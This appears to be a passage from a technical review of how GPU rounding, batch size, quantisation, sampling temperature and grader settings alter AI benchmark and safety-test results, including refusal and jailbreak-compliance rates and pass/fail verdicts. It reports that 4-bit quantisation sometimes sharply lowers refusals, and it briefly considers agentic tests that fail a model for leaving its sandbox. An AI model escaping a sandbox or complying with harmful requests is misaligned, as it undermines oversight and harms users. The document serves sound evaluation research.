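Switching off CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points across the models tested.

Differences of this size rarely changed how the models ranked. The order matched the one under Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B scored higher than R1-Qwen-7B under Transformers (35.9% to 33.3%) but lower under LMDeploy (35.4% to 35.9%). A comparison between two models is therefore fairly safe if the gap is large, but a gap of two or three points on a test of 198 questions could reverse with a change of software.

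Readers often can't check for this. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the inference engine.

### Tool-using agents and larger models

None of these experiments tested agents that use tools, though Pape and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tang and Zheng on how serving software affects tests of tool use. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters. Thinking Machines tested a 235-billion-parameter model and got 80 different responses to one prompt, but the prompt had no right answer to score.

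It is hard to guess how agents would compare. The HumanEval results suggest that an agent could write different code and still complete its task. But a different command can change the files or error messages the agent sees next, and a long task has many steps at which two runs could diverge.

It is also hard to extrapolate from one model size to another. Among the three Qwen3 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the rate of changed answers in BF16 was 9.7% at 8 billion parameters, 8.0% at 14 billion and 9.2% at 32 billion. Yuan and colleagues warn that models above 70 billion parameters may behave differently. A larger model may assign higher probabilities to its answers on a given set of questions, but evaluators tend to give stronger models harder questions and let them reason at greater length.

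None of these figures is an error rate for a safety test. The most similar safety test is probably a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in which the model reasons at length before answering, since its format is close to that of the medical exam questions. A refusal test is less similar, because the first few tokens can often determine whether the model refuses, and the grader may count many different wordings as the same result.

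## Refusal tests under different batch sizes and precision formats

Researchers have measured how batch size affects refusals, though mostly in models with fewer than four billion parameters. In 16-bit formats, changing the batch size alters the safety label on about 1% of prompts for a typical model, and many of those alterations are grading errors caused by changes in wording. Compressing the weights to 4 bits usually changes more labels and can also shift the overall refusal rate.

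### Refusals at different batch sizes

Kadadekar ran four studies of open models in FP16 with greedy decoding, served with vLLM. Batching by a server is different from "batch prompting", which puts several questions into one prompt and so changes the model's input. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) reports that a model's internal refusal signal weakens as the prompt includes more questions, but that effect comes from the input, not from rounding.

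The initial study tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Kadadekar used both safety prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias) and capability questions to see whether batching affects safety in particular or outputs in general. Across 31,410 scored responses, safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%.

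Most of the changed labels were grading errors. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidates by hand and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. In some of the others, the model had rephrased a refusal and the grading program had failed to recognise it. That implies a corrected rate of about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600, which is close to the rate for capability labels. The apparent excess on safety prompts may therefore come mainly from the grader, since a program can check a multiple-choice letter more reliably than a refusal.

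The correction depends on one reviewer, and people often disagree about what counts as a refusal. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, had two people independently label 100 responses. Their agreement on whether a response was a refusal was only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A typical keyword program did badly on the same sample, which over-represented difficult cases. It didn't recognise the curly apostrophe that one model family used in its refusals, and it searched only the first 200 characters, so it missed refusals that began later. Even without these two faults, the program missed 40% of refusals.

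Kadadekar then extended the batch test to 15 models in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026). Each model answered about 950 prompts at six batch sizes. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% for TinyLlama-1.1B to 2.39% for phi-2. The average was 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for capability labels, so the higher rate of change on safety prompts in the smaller study didn't generalise. Labels moved towards refusal 159 times and towards compliance 81 times.

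These rates come from a pattern-matching program, and nobody checked them by hand. If the same small share of changes were real as in the three-model study, the average would be about 0.2%. The rates also cover more than refusals. Of the 470 safety prompts, 220 are harmful requests and jailbreaks, 200 test for social bias, and 50 test for truthfulness. A low rate can also mean that a model refused few prompts to begin with. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, refused only 25 at batch size 1. The pooled figures leave out a separate test of three larger models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters.

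The method of safety training had no detectable relationship with a model's flip rate. The flip rate correlated strongly with how often the model's text changed at all when the batch size changed (0.91 across the 15 models). This makes sense because a repeatable grader can change a label only if the text changes. Evaluators can measure how often the text changes by comparing two sets of texts, without grading either.

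On a shared server, an evaluator's prompt runs alongside other people's requests, so Kadadekar also tested whether the content of those requests matters. The three small models answered each prompt alone, then in batches with seven other requests. These were harmless requests, jailbreaks, requests that models tend to refuse, or a mixture. Refusal rates did not detectably differ, as expected if only the amount of work affects the order of addition. But the study could not have detected a difference smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. *Technical Report 143*, a fuller account, adds that the requests demonstrably shared a batch in only 22% of observations.

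A few labels did change in that study, and 28 of the 31 moved in the unsafe direction. These flips occurred between a prompt run alone and the same prompt run in a batch, so they are not evidence that the content of the other prompts in the batch mattered. They also come from three conditions with about ten flips each, and the same few fragile prompts may have flipped in all three. Flips in the 15-model study mostly went the other way, so the direction probably depends on the models and prompts.

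To test the cause, Kadadekar reran on an H100 55 cases in which the score had changed in the initial study. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With its batch-invariant kernels, no label or text changed. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips on that server, but 22 out of 55 doesn't estimate how often flips occur, because Kadadekar chose cases that had flipped before. Fewer than half of these cases flipped again, and only 15 flipped in the original direction, so a list of fragile prompts may be of little use after a change of hardware or software.

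### Batch order and 8-bit arithmetic

Abbas and colleagues ran an independent check with a different inference engine, Hugging Face Transformers. They gave three small models 520 harmful requests in batches of eight, once in the original order and once shuffled. Shuffling changes which prompts share a batch, and therefore how much padding the software adds to make them equally long.

In FP16, the label changed on one prompt (0.2%) for SmolLM2-1.7B and on seven (1.3%) for Gemma-3-1B, rates similar to Kadadekar's. The researchers then repeated the test with LLM.int8(), a popular method that stores a model's weights as 8-bit integers and does most of its matrix multiplications with them. With this method, 35 labels changed for SmolLM2 and 50 for Gemma. The third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused almost everything, so its labels had little room to change, though shuffling still altered 19% of its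 8-bit responses.

The problem arises just before the integer addition, which itself gives the same result in any order. The software first rounds the numbers passing between layers to 8-bit integers. Other parts of the model still use 16-bit arithmetic, and a tiny difference from one of them can change which integer a number rounds to. Storing FP32 totals in BF16 has the same effect on a small difference between them, but the 8-bit integer steps are coarser.

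Abbas and colleagues confirmed the explanation on multiple-choice questions. Rearranging the batch changed up to 6.4% of 8-bit answers but no more than 0.6% of FP16 answers. When they kept the numbers between layers in 16 bits, the 8-bit model became as stable as the FP16 one. NF4, which stores weights in 4 bits but calculates in FP16, was just as stable, with at most 0.4% of answers changing, so a 4-bit model can be less sensitive to batching than an 8-bit one.

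The refusal rate changed much less than the labels on individual prompts. In 8-bit, SmolLM2-1.7B refused 15 prompts only in the original order and 20 others only in the shuffled order, a net change of one percentage point in the refusal rate.

### The same weights in a different format

Switching a model between BF16 and FP16 changes how its calculations are rounded but leaves its weights almost unchanged. Quantisation also changes the precision format, but it replaces the weights with much coarser 8-bit or 4-bit approximations, which amounts to a slightly different model. An evaluator who has tested the original therefore hasn't tested the quantised copy, even if both run on identical hardware.

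There is little direct evidence on how often an ordinary refusal test gives different labels in BF16 and FP16. Kadadekar's batch studies used FP16 throughout. The closest comparison is the mathematics and coding tests by Du and colleagues, where sometimes as few as 2% of scores changed. A refusal depends on fewer tokens than a calculation, so refusal labels could well change less often than those scores, but that is only an inference.

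Changing the software while keeping the same weights and format seems to have a modest effect. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran BF16 models in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp. Compliance rates differed by 2.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B, on different sets of prompts. Neither difference was statistically significant.

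In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a deliberate search can find inputs that a model refuses in one precision format but answers in another, though an undirected search rarely does.

### Quantised weights

Quantisation can change many individual labels while barely changing the overall rate of harmful responses. Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 562 harmful requests. For each request, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. This "forced start" leaves many responses close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Compared with BF16, 8-bit quantisation changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but it changed the share of harmful responses by no more than 1.2 points.

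The 4-bit copies changed about twice as many labels, and one model's rate of harmful responses also rose. A judge model rated Qwen2.5-3B's responses harmful for 18.0% of the requests in BF16 and 24.2% in 4-bit. Kaya's own labels suggest a larger increase of 19 points, but with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge concerns replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply.

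Llama-3.2-3B moved in the other direction on a different test, which used 400 jailbreak prompts and no forced start. It complied with 45.0% of the prompts in BF16 but only 34.8% in 4-bit. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effects. In six other copies, Kaya replaced the 4-bit rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of equal size. On average, these replacements hardly changed the rate, though individual copies moved Llama's by as much as 7 points. Reversing the sign of the real errors also reversed the estimated shift, though neither reversed shift was significant by itself. These results suggest that the particular pattern of rounding errors determines whether a quantised model complies more or less, and that there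 is no general tendency an evaluator could correct for.

Other studies have found much larger shifts. Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points even though a standard measure of text quality stayed about the same or improved. The table compares this study with the other two, and for Kadadekar's results it gives the largest change in either direction, as scored by a judge model.

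| Study | Format | Models | Labels that changed | Change in compliance or non-refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya, forced start | 8-bit | 3 | 3–10% | −1.2 to +0.7 |
| Kaya, forced start | 4-bit | 3 | 8–19% | −1.6 to +6.2 |
| Abbas and colleagues | 4-bit (NF4) | 8 | 1–28% | −1.2 to +18.5 |
| Kadadekar | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | – | Up to 2.6 |
| Kadadekar | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | – | Up to 2.7 |
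| Kadadekar | 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | – | Up to 57 |
| Kadadekar | 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | – | Up to 51 |

The method of quantisation can matter more than the number of bits. On harmful requests from AdvBench, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version but by only 0.4 points in the NF4 version that Abbas and colleagues tested. Part of that gap could come from the graders, since the largest drop in Kadadekar's study, 68 points with GPTQ, was at most 51 points when the judge model graded the responses.

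Grading also inflated the effect that Abbas and colleagues measured. A corrected keyword program recorded an average 4.7-point fall in refusals with NF4 across their eight models. After they calibrated the program against human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Responses that neither refused nor gave harmful help made up the difference.

Large drops in refusal are not typical of 4-bit models. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families and collected about 322,000 responses. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantisation. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In a test of harmful medical requests, *The Effect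 of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports FP16 refusal rates from 10% to 75% across five models, a larger difference than any change from quantisation.

FP8 has received less attention in refusal tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that Gemma-7B answered 92.9% of jailbreak prompts safely at full precision and 92.4% in FP8. The standard deviations were 1.5 and 2.2 points, so this is no evidence of a difference. With another method, SmoothQuant, the same model gave invalid answers to 99.8% of the prompts. Its rate of unsafe answers was therefore 0%, which could be mistaken for a perfect score if nobody checked that the responses made sense.

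An operator can also quantise the cached results for earlier tokens without quantising the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for six models on 520 harmful requests. An 8-bit cache turned at most 3.2% of a model's refusals into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused, but its refusal rate only fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, so almost as many requests must have changed from compliance to refusal.

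Batch size in FP16 has a small effect by comparison. Kadadekar's batch experiments changed between 0% and 2.4% of safety labels, before any correction for grading errors, while 4-bit weights changed between 1% and 28% in the studies by Kaya and by Abbas and colleagues. Kadadekar therefore advises evaluators to check quantisation first and batch size second. Quantisation is also easier to control, because the quantised weights stay fixed and an evaluator can test the exact copy that users will receive, whereas batch size changes with traffic.

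### Different seeds and temperatures

Random sampling changes more labels than batch size does. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled the responses as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. The table shows how often the label changed among the five responses at a single temperature.

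| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The seed shouldn't matter at temperature 0, so the changes need another explanation. One cause is that the models' responses varied between runs. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. Larsen ran vLLM with a batch size of 32 and no settings to make the arithmetic repeatable, and thinks floating-point differences in batched processing probably caused the variation. That fits the batch experiments, but Larsen didn't test it by fixing the batches or changing the kernels.

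The judge also caused some of the changes. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same response differently each time. Among prompts with five identical responses, the judge's labels differed for 1 of 643 from Llama and 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The number is probably higher, because the judge could be equally inconsistent when the responses differ. If it were inconsistent on 5.8% of all 876 prompts, as it was on those 154, it would produce about 51 changes by itself. Larsen couldn't check the other two models.

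Even without judge noise, these rates would not be comparable with Kadadekar's. Five responses are more likely to include a disagreement than two, and so are responses sorted into three labels rather than just refusal and compliance. When Larsen merged partial help with either refusal or compliance, the average rate across all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4% or 17.8%, respectively. Larsen's prompts also included many borderline cases. In a separate analysis of Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests had unstable labels, while none of the 15 about self-harm did.

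A more useful figure for an evaluator who runs each prompt once is how often that run's label matches the majority label from repeated runs. When a different judge labelled Llama's responses, a single response matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. As with quantisation, labels can change on individual prompts without moving the overall rate much. Prasad and Pal found that their measure of changed decisions reached 53% at temperature 1 for vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

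## When changed answers change a pass or fail verdict, and when they cannot

Verdicts are even steadier than scores, because most evaluations only check which side of a pass line the score is on. Whether changed answers also change the verdict depends mainly on how many there are and how close the score is to the line.

### From changed labels to a changed score

Suppose laboratories A and B run the same $N$ harmful prompts on the same model in different configurations. Between A and B, $a$ labels flip from refusal to jailbreak and $b$ flip the other way. As with benchmark answers, the score changes by $(a-b)/N$. If $F = a + b$ is the total number of flips, then

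$$\left|\frac{a-b}{N}\right| \le \frac{F}{N}$$

If three labels out of 1,000 change, the failure rate can move by at most 0.3 percentage points, whatever caused the changes.

The score usually moves by less than $F/N$ because some flips cancel. If the flips are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical size of $a-b$ is $\sqrt{F}$, so four times as many flips typically move the score only twice as far. If a share $d$ of the flips go towards failure, the average movement is $(2d-1)F/N$, which grows in proportion to $F$. A slight imbalance therefore hardly matters among five flips but can outweigh the random movement among 400.

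It helps to compare these movements with the sampling error of the score. A test's prompts stand for a much larger set of possible requests, and a different set of $N$ prompts would give a somewhat different score. If the model fails on a share $p$ of all such requests, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points. Laboratories A and B use the same prompts, so sampling error can't make their scores differ, but it limits how precisely either score estimates the failure rate on other prompts. Flips that move the score by much less than 0.69 points therefore barely change what an evaluator knows about the model. They can still change the verdict if the pass rule doesn't account for sampling error.

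### A thousand prompts at two flip rates

The following examples use two flip rates. The lower, 0.16%, is Kadadekar's hand-corrected rate for batch-size changes in three small models. The higher, 9.7%, is the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that differed between BF16 and FP32 when Zhu and colleagues tested it on medical, legal and financial questions. Neither is an estimate for any particular safety test, and the calculations assume that flips are independent.

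If 0.16% of labels change, that is about 1.6 in every 1,000. Even if they all change in the same direction, the score moves by 0.16 points, less than a quarter of the 0.69-point sampling error at a 5% failure rate. If each direction is equally likely, the score typically moves by 0.13 points, and combining that with the sampling error gives a total of 0.70 points.

At a flip rate of 9.7%, about 97 of 1,000 labels change. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the score typically moves by about one point, but if they all go the same way it moves by 9.7. In Kadadekar's 15-model study, about two-thirds of the flips went towards refusal. The same share among 97 flips would move the score by about 3.2 points on average.

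The higher rate, 9.7%, can't apply to a model that fails on only 5% of prompts in both laboratories. About 48 of the 50 failures in laboratory A would have to become refusals in laboratory B, while about 48 other prompts became failures. Even if each laboratory's failures fell on prompts at random, the two would disagree on 2 × 5% × 95%, or 9.5%, of prompts. A rate of 9.7% makes more sense for a test with a score nearer 50%, such as a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. At a score of 50%, the sampling error is 1.58 points, which is again larger than the typical movement from balanced flips.

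The table shows the chance that a model that passes in laboratory A fails in laboratory B, if flips are equally likely to go either way. The left column is the number of extra failures that would move the score past the pass/fail threshold.

| Extra failures needed | 0.16% of labels flip | 9.7% of labels flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 32% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 17% |
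| 20 | Almost 0 | 2.4% |
| 30 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

At the lower rate, the verdict is in doubt only if the score is within a few prompts of the pass/fail threshold. At the higher rate, that margin is about 20 prompts, or two percentage points, on either side.

The same calculation works for the 300-item phishing-style test with a 5% pass line, where a model fails at 16 jailbreaks. At a flip rate of 0.16%, a model with 12 jailbreaks in laboratory A has about a 0.01% chance of failing in laboratory B, and a model with 15 has a 17% chance.

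### When a single failure fails the model

Some rules allow no failures at all. An evaluator might refuse to clear a model that gives even one usable set of instructions for a nerve agent. Flips can't cancel under such a rule, because a prompt that changes to a refusal doesn't make up for one that changes to a failure. If each label flips with probability $r$, the chance of at least one flip in $N$ prompts is

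$$1-(1-r)^N$$

With 1,000 prompts and a flip rate of 0.16%, the chance of at least one flip is 80%. If half of the flips are towards failure, the rate of new failures is 0.08%, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. With 300 prompts that chance is 21%, and it drops below 5% only when the test has fewer than about 65 prompts. Adding prompts therefore makes a zero-failure result less stable, even though it makes an average more stable.

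These figures are probably too high for a model that had no failures in laboratory A. The borrowed rate comes from models that sometimes complied, and a model that refused every prompt probably has fewer close decisions. The rate is also based on only 17 confirmed flips. If the true rate were half as high, the 55% would fall to 33%.

A model that fails none of 1,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. If laboratory B then finds one failure, the two results do not really conflict, even though one is a pass and the other a fail.

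The independence assumption matters here too, because many safety tests include several variants of the same request, and their labels may flip together. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten variants each, and all ten labels for a request always flip together. At a flip rate of 0.16%, the chance of any flip falls from 80% to 15%, but when one happens, ten labels change. At 9.7%, the score typically moves by about three points instead of one.

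### Repeat runs of real safety tests

Two runs of an ordinary safety test can differ by about as much as the sampling error. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran one version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, twice with greedy decoding. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 3.0% of its answers were unsafe in one run and 3.9% in the other. On 1,200 AILuminate prompts, the rates were 4.8% and 5.4%. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench responses and 55% of the AILuminate responses were identical in both runs.

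The AILuminate gap is about seven prompts and is close to the sampling error of 0.63 points. With a pass line at 5%, the model would have passed in one run and failed in the other. Latif and colleagues report the gap as run-to-run variation. Rounding probably contributed, but inconsistency in the judge model may have too.

The repeat run also undermines one comparison in their paper but leaves another intact. On SORRY-Bench, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of prompts in one run and 3.9% in the other. A later training stage of the same model also gave unsafe answers to 3.9%, which does not show that it was less safe. On AILuminate, the later stage scored 9.8% and the earlier stage scored 4.8% and 5.4%, a gap much too large for this amount of variation to explain.

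Smaller tests vary more between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often models refuse harmful requests than harmless ones on similar topics, using 100 of each. Re-running a test moved this difference by 1 to 6 percentage points. On plainly worded requests, three of their four models had differences of 82, 81 and 79 points, so a second run could easily reorder them. The fourth, Mistral-7B, had a difference of only 37 points, so a shift of that size would not move it out of last place.

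### Rounding and settings in the grader

When the grader is a language model, it has its own rounding, batch size and decoding settings. Two laboratories can disagree on a label because the tested model's text changed or because the grader labelled the same text differently. If the first happens on a share $t$ of prompts and the second on a share $g$, the labels differ on at most $t+g$ of them. Making the tested model bitwise reproducible removes only $t$.

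The grader's settings can matter much more than its rounding. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) maintains an evaluation program called aisev, which it released as open-source software in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that aisev calls its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the company that serves the grader applies its default temperature of 1.0. The grader therefore samples its verdicts at random, and on items near the boundary they disagreed up to about 50% of the time over 20 identical runs. If a test had seven items whose verdicts were as random as a coin toss, two runs would typically differ by about two failures from those items alone.

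This variation comes from random sampling, not from rounding, and an evaluator can remove most of it by setting the temperature to 0. Tamba tested what remained, using 690 calls to graders from two providers. One or two of seven borderline items got different verdicts even when the grader was limited to its single most likely token. Random sampling can't explain that. Rounding that changes with batch size is a plausible cause, but an outsider can't see what hardware or software a provider used for each call. The seven items were borderline, so the result doesn't give a flip rate for a whole test.

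In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses five times each. The average standard deviation of its scores was 1.01 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some graders asked to choose the safer of two responses change their votes between runs, even at temperature 0. It attributes this to small numerical noise combined with nearly equal logits for the two options. If so, a changed vote isn't necessarily an error, because the two responses may be about equally safe.

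Evaluators can't always set the temperature. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer the setting, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of 0.

In the largest of these grader studies, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four graders each judged the same fixed responses from ten models ten times at temperature 0. Between two runs, 0.13% to 9.7% of individual verdicts differed, depending on the grader and benchmark. (The match with the 9.7% from Zhu and colleagues is a coincidence.) With the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of individual verdicts changed, yet no model switched between beating the reference model and losing to it. With two noisier graders, both versions of Claude Sonnet, the models in the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

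Ayyagari tested general helpfulness, not safety, and did not isolate the cause of the flips. Ayyagari also found that many models ranked next to each other were too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts, a problem that a perfectly repeatable grader would not have fixed.

### Verdicts that rounding cannot change

The strongest guarantee of an unchanged verdict is for two runs to perform the same operations in the same order, from the prompt to the grader's last token, because every bit then matches. Evaluators can achieve this on hardware they control. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that all 34 repeated model calls and both repeated agent episodes matched bit for bit on the researchers' own server. On an outside service, with random sampling and a fixed seed, none of four repeated calls matched. The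 guarantee no longer holds if the GPU type changes or other traffic shares the batch.

Different operations still give the same text if, at every step, the margin between the top two logits is more than twice the largest logit error. This condition is practical for a test where the model immediately answers with one letter, because each item has only one margin to check. It is much harder to meet for a long response, where a single near-tie breaks it. The evaluator also needs a reliable limit on the error between the two configurations, and a limit measured between one pair of GPUs may not hold for another pair.

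A change in the text doesn't change the verdict if the labels stay the same. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gives an example with clinical agents, which place medical orders on a doctor's behalf. When requests ran one at a time, greedy decoding produced the same text every time. With other traffic on the server, 4 of 12 test cases produced more than one text over 20 repeats, but only the wording differed, not the orders. The verdict of a refusal test can also stay the same if the grader labels what the model did and not how it phrased its answer. A program that looks for fixed phrases gives less protection against changes in wording.

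Changed labels cannot change the verdict if the score is further than $F/N$ from the pass line, even if every flip goes in the same direction. An evaluator who has labels from both configurations can count $F$ exactly, but already knows both verdicts. Predicting the verdict under a third configuration requires an estimate of $F$. Suppose a comparison of 1,000 prompts finds no flips. The true flip rate is then unlikely to exceed 0.3%, or three flips per 1,000 prompts. At that rate, the chance of ten or more flips in 1,000 prompts is only about one in 1,000, so the verdict is fairly safe for a model ten prompts from the line. This works only if the third configuration resembles the ones compared. A comparison of two batch sizes, for example, is little help in predicting how many labels would flip in a 4-bit copy of the model.

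In practice, a score's distance from the pass line protects more verdicts than any of the other conditions. If a test allows a model to comply with at most 5% of harmful requests, a model that complies with 30% will fail on any GPU, and one that complies with 1% of 1,000 requests would have to comply with 41 more to fail.

### Verdicts that rounding can change

A changed answer can alter the verdict on a test of any size if the score is close enough to the threshold, but more scores are that close on a small test. In a dangerous-capability test with 20 tasks, one changed outcome moves the score by five percentage points. If the developer places a model in the next risk tier when it completes half of the tasks, a model that completes nine is one changed outcome away from that tier.

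When the pass line depends on a reference system's results, an evaluator has to count flips in both the reference and the system being tested. If AILuminate's reference gives 20 violating responses, for example, a chatbot can give up to 30 and still earn "Good". Each flip in the reference's results moves that limit by one and a half responses.

Rounding is more likely to change long responses because they contain many close decisions between tokens. In BF16, the text of a long chain of reasoning usually changes with the configuration. Most of those changes may not affect the label, but the margins no longer guarantee this, so an evaluator has to measure how often the labels change.

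Agents have the same problem, and their actions also change what they see next. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared pairs of runs in which tool-using models received identical prompts at temperature 0. The raw output matched in 100 of 180 pairs. Of the other 80, 43 differed from the first step and 37 diverged later. In some diverging pairs, the two runs reached the same tools by different routes, which need not affect the result. In others, one run left out the required format for calling a tool, which could turn a success into a failure.

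After two agent runs diverge, an evaluator learns very little from comparing them step by step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* re-ran agent tasks on the outside service, and 52 of 56 calls no longer had the same input as in the original run. The evaluator can then compare only the outcomes, and agent tests often have too few tasks for a precise comparison.

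The verdicts most likely to change combine several of these features. For example, an evaluator might give a model a dozen long agentic tasks and fail it if it leaves its sandbox even once. This rule may well be right, because one escape is important evidence about what the model can do. But under this rule, a pass in one configuration is weak evidence that the model will pass in the next.

### Does repeated sampling solve the problem?

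One objection is that evaluators shouldn't rely on a single greedy response, because users normally get randomly sampled ones. Larsen's refusal tests at different temperatures suggest that sampling changes far more labels than rounding does. If evaluators sample each prompt many times and average the results, rounding should be a small part of the variation they have already accounted for.

For an average failure rate, the objection is mostly right. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator draws $K$ independent responses to each. If the evaluator repeats the whole test with the same prompts, the standard deviation of the score is at most

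$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000\,K}}$$

This is 0.69 points for one response per prompt, 0.22 for ten and 0.07 for 100. Averaging over more responses reduces the effect of rounding along with the other random variation. Repeating a greedy run on a fixed configuration doesn't help in the same way, because it can return the same bits every time.

Averaging repeated runs narrows the range of true pass rates for which the verdict is uncertain, but doesn't eliminate it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a coding agent completed between 28.8% and 32.4% of its tasks in each of ten runs with the same setup at a temperature of 1. With a pass line at 30%, some runs would have passed and others failed. The average of all ten, 31.4%, is a much better estimate of the agent's true rate, but a model with a true rate of 30% would still have about an even chance of passing, however many runs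 the evaluator averaged.

More samples can't remove a real shift in failure rate between configurations. If a model fails 4.9% of the time in one format and 5.1% in another, more samples make two laboratories using those formats disagree more consistently about whether it meets a 5% threshold. There is little evidence that ordinary rounding shifts failure rates in one direction, but 4-bit weights sometimes do.

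Some evaluators combine the samples for each prompt by majority vote. A small shift in the probabilities can again flip a prompt's label, for example from pass to fail if the model's failure rate on it rises from 49% to 51%. Averaging the individual results avoids this.

Majority votes also take many repeats to settle. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two GPT graders compare the same pairs of responses 50 times at the default temperature. On average, about 14% of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. Yagubyan chose pairs in which the two responses were similar in quality, so clearer cases would need fewer repeats.

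Under a zero-tolerance rule, repeated sampling makes a pass harder to reproduce. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts. A test that samples one response to each of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one failure, while a test that samples ten responses to each has a 63% chance. The extra samples help reveal a rare failure that a smaller test would probably miss. But the verdict depends on the number of attempts, so two laboratories that use different numbers could disagree even if their arithmetic matched bit for bit.

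## Ways to make results repeatable, and what they cost

Evaluators can reduce rounding differences by making the computer add the same numbers in the same order every time, which gives identical bits. They can also use more precise arithmetic, so that the order seldom matters and a match is likely but not certain. Most methods that fix the order work on only one type of GPU. The few that work across types are slow or cover only part of the model.

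### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels give a request the same result whatever else the server is processing. Thinking Machines wrote them for the three operations that add many numbers. Its normalisation kernel always processes each token on a single core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. Its matrix multiplication kernel uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for every batch, and never splits a sum between cores. These restrictions made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library.

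Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because the sum over earlier tokens can be too long for one core. An ordinary kernel splits the sum into more or fewer pieces depending on the load. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead, so 1,000 earlier tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The server must also put new tokens into the cache before the sum begins, so that stored and new tokens don't fall into separate blocks.

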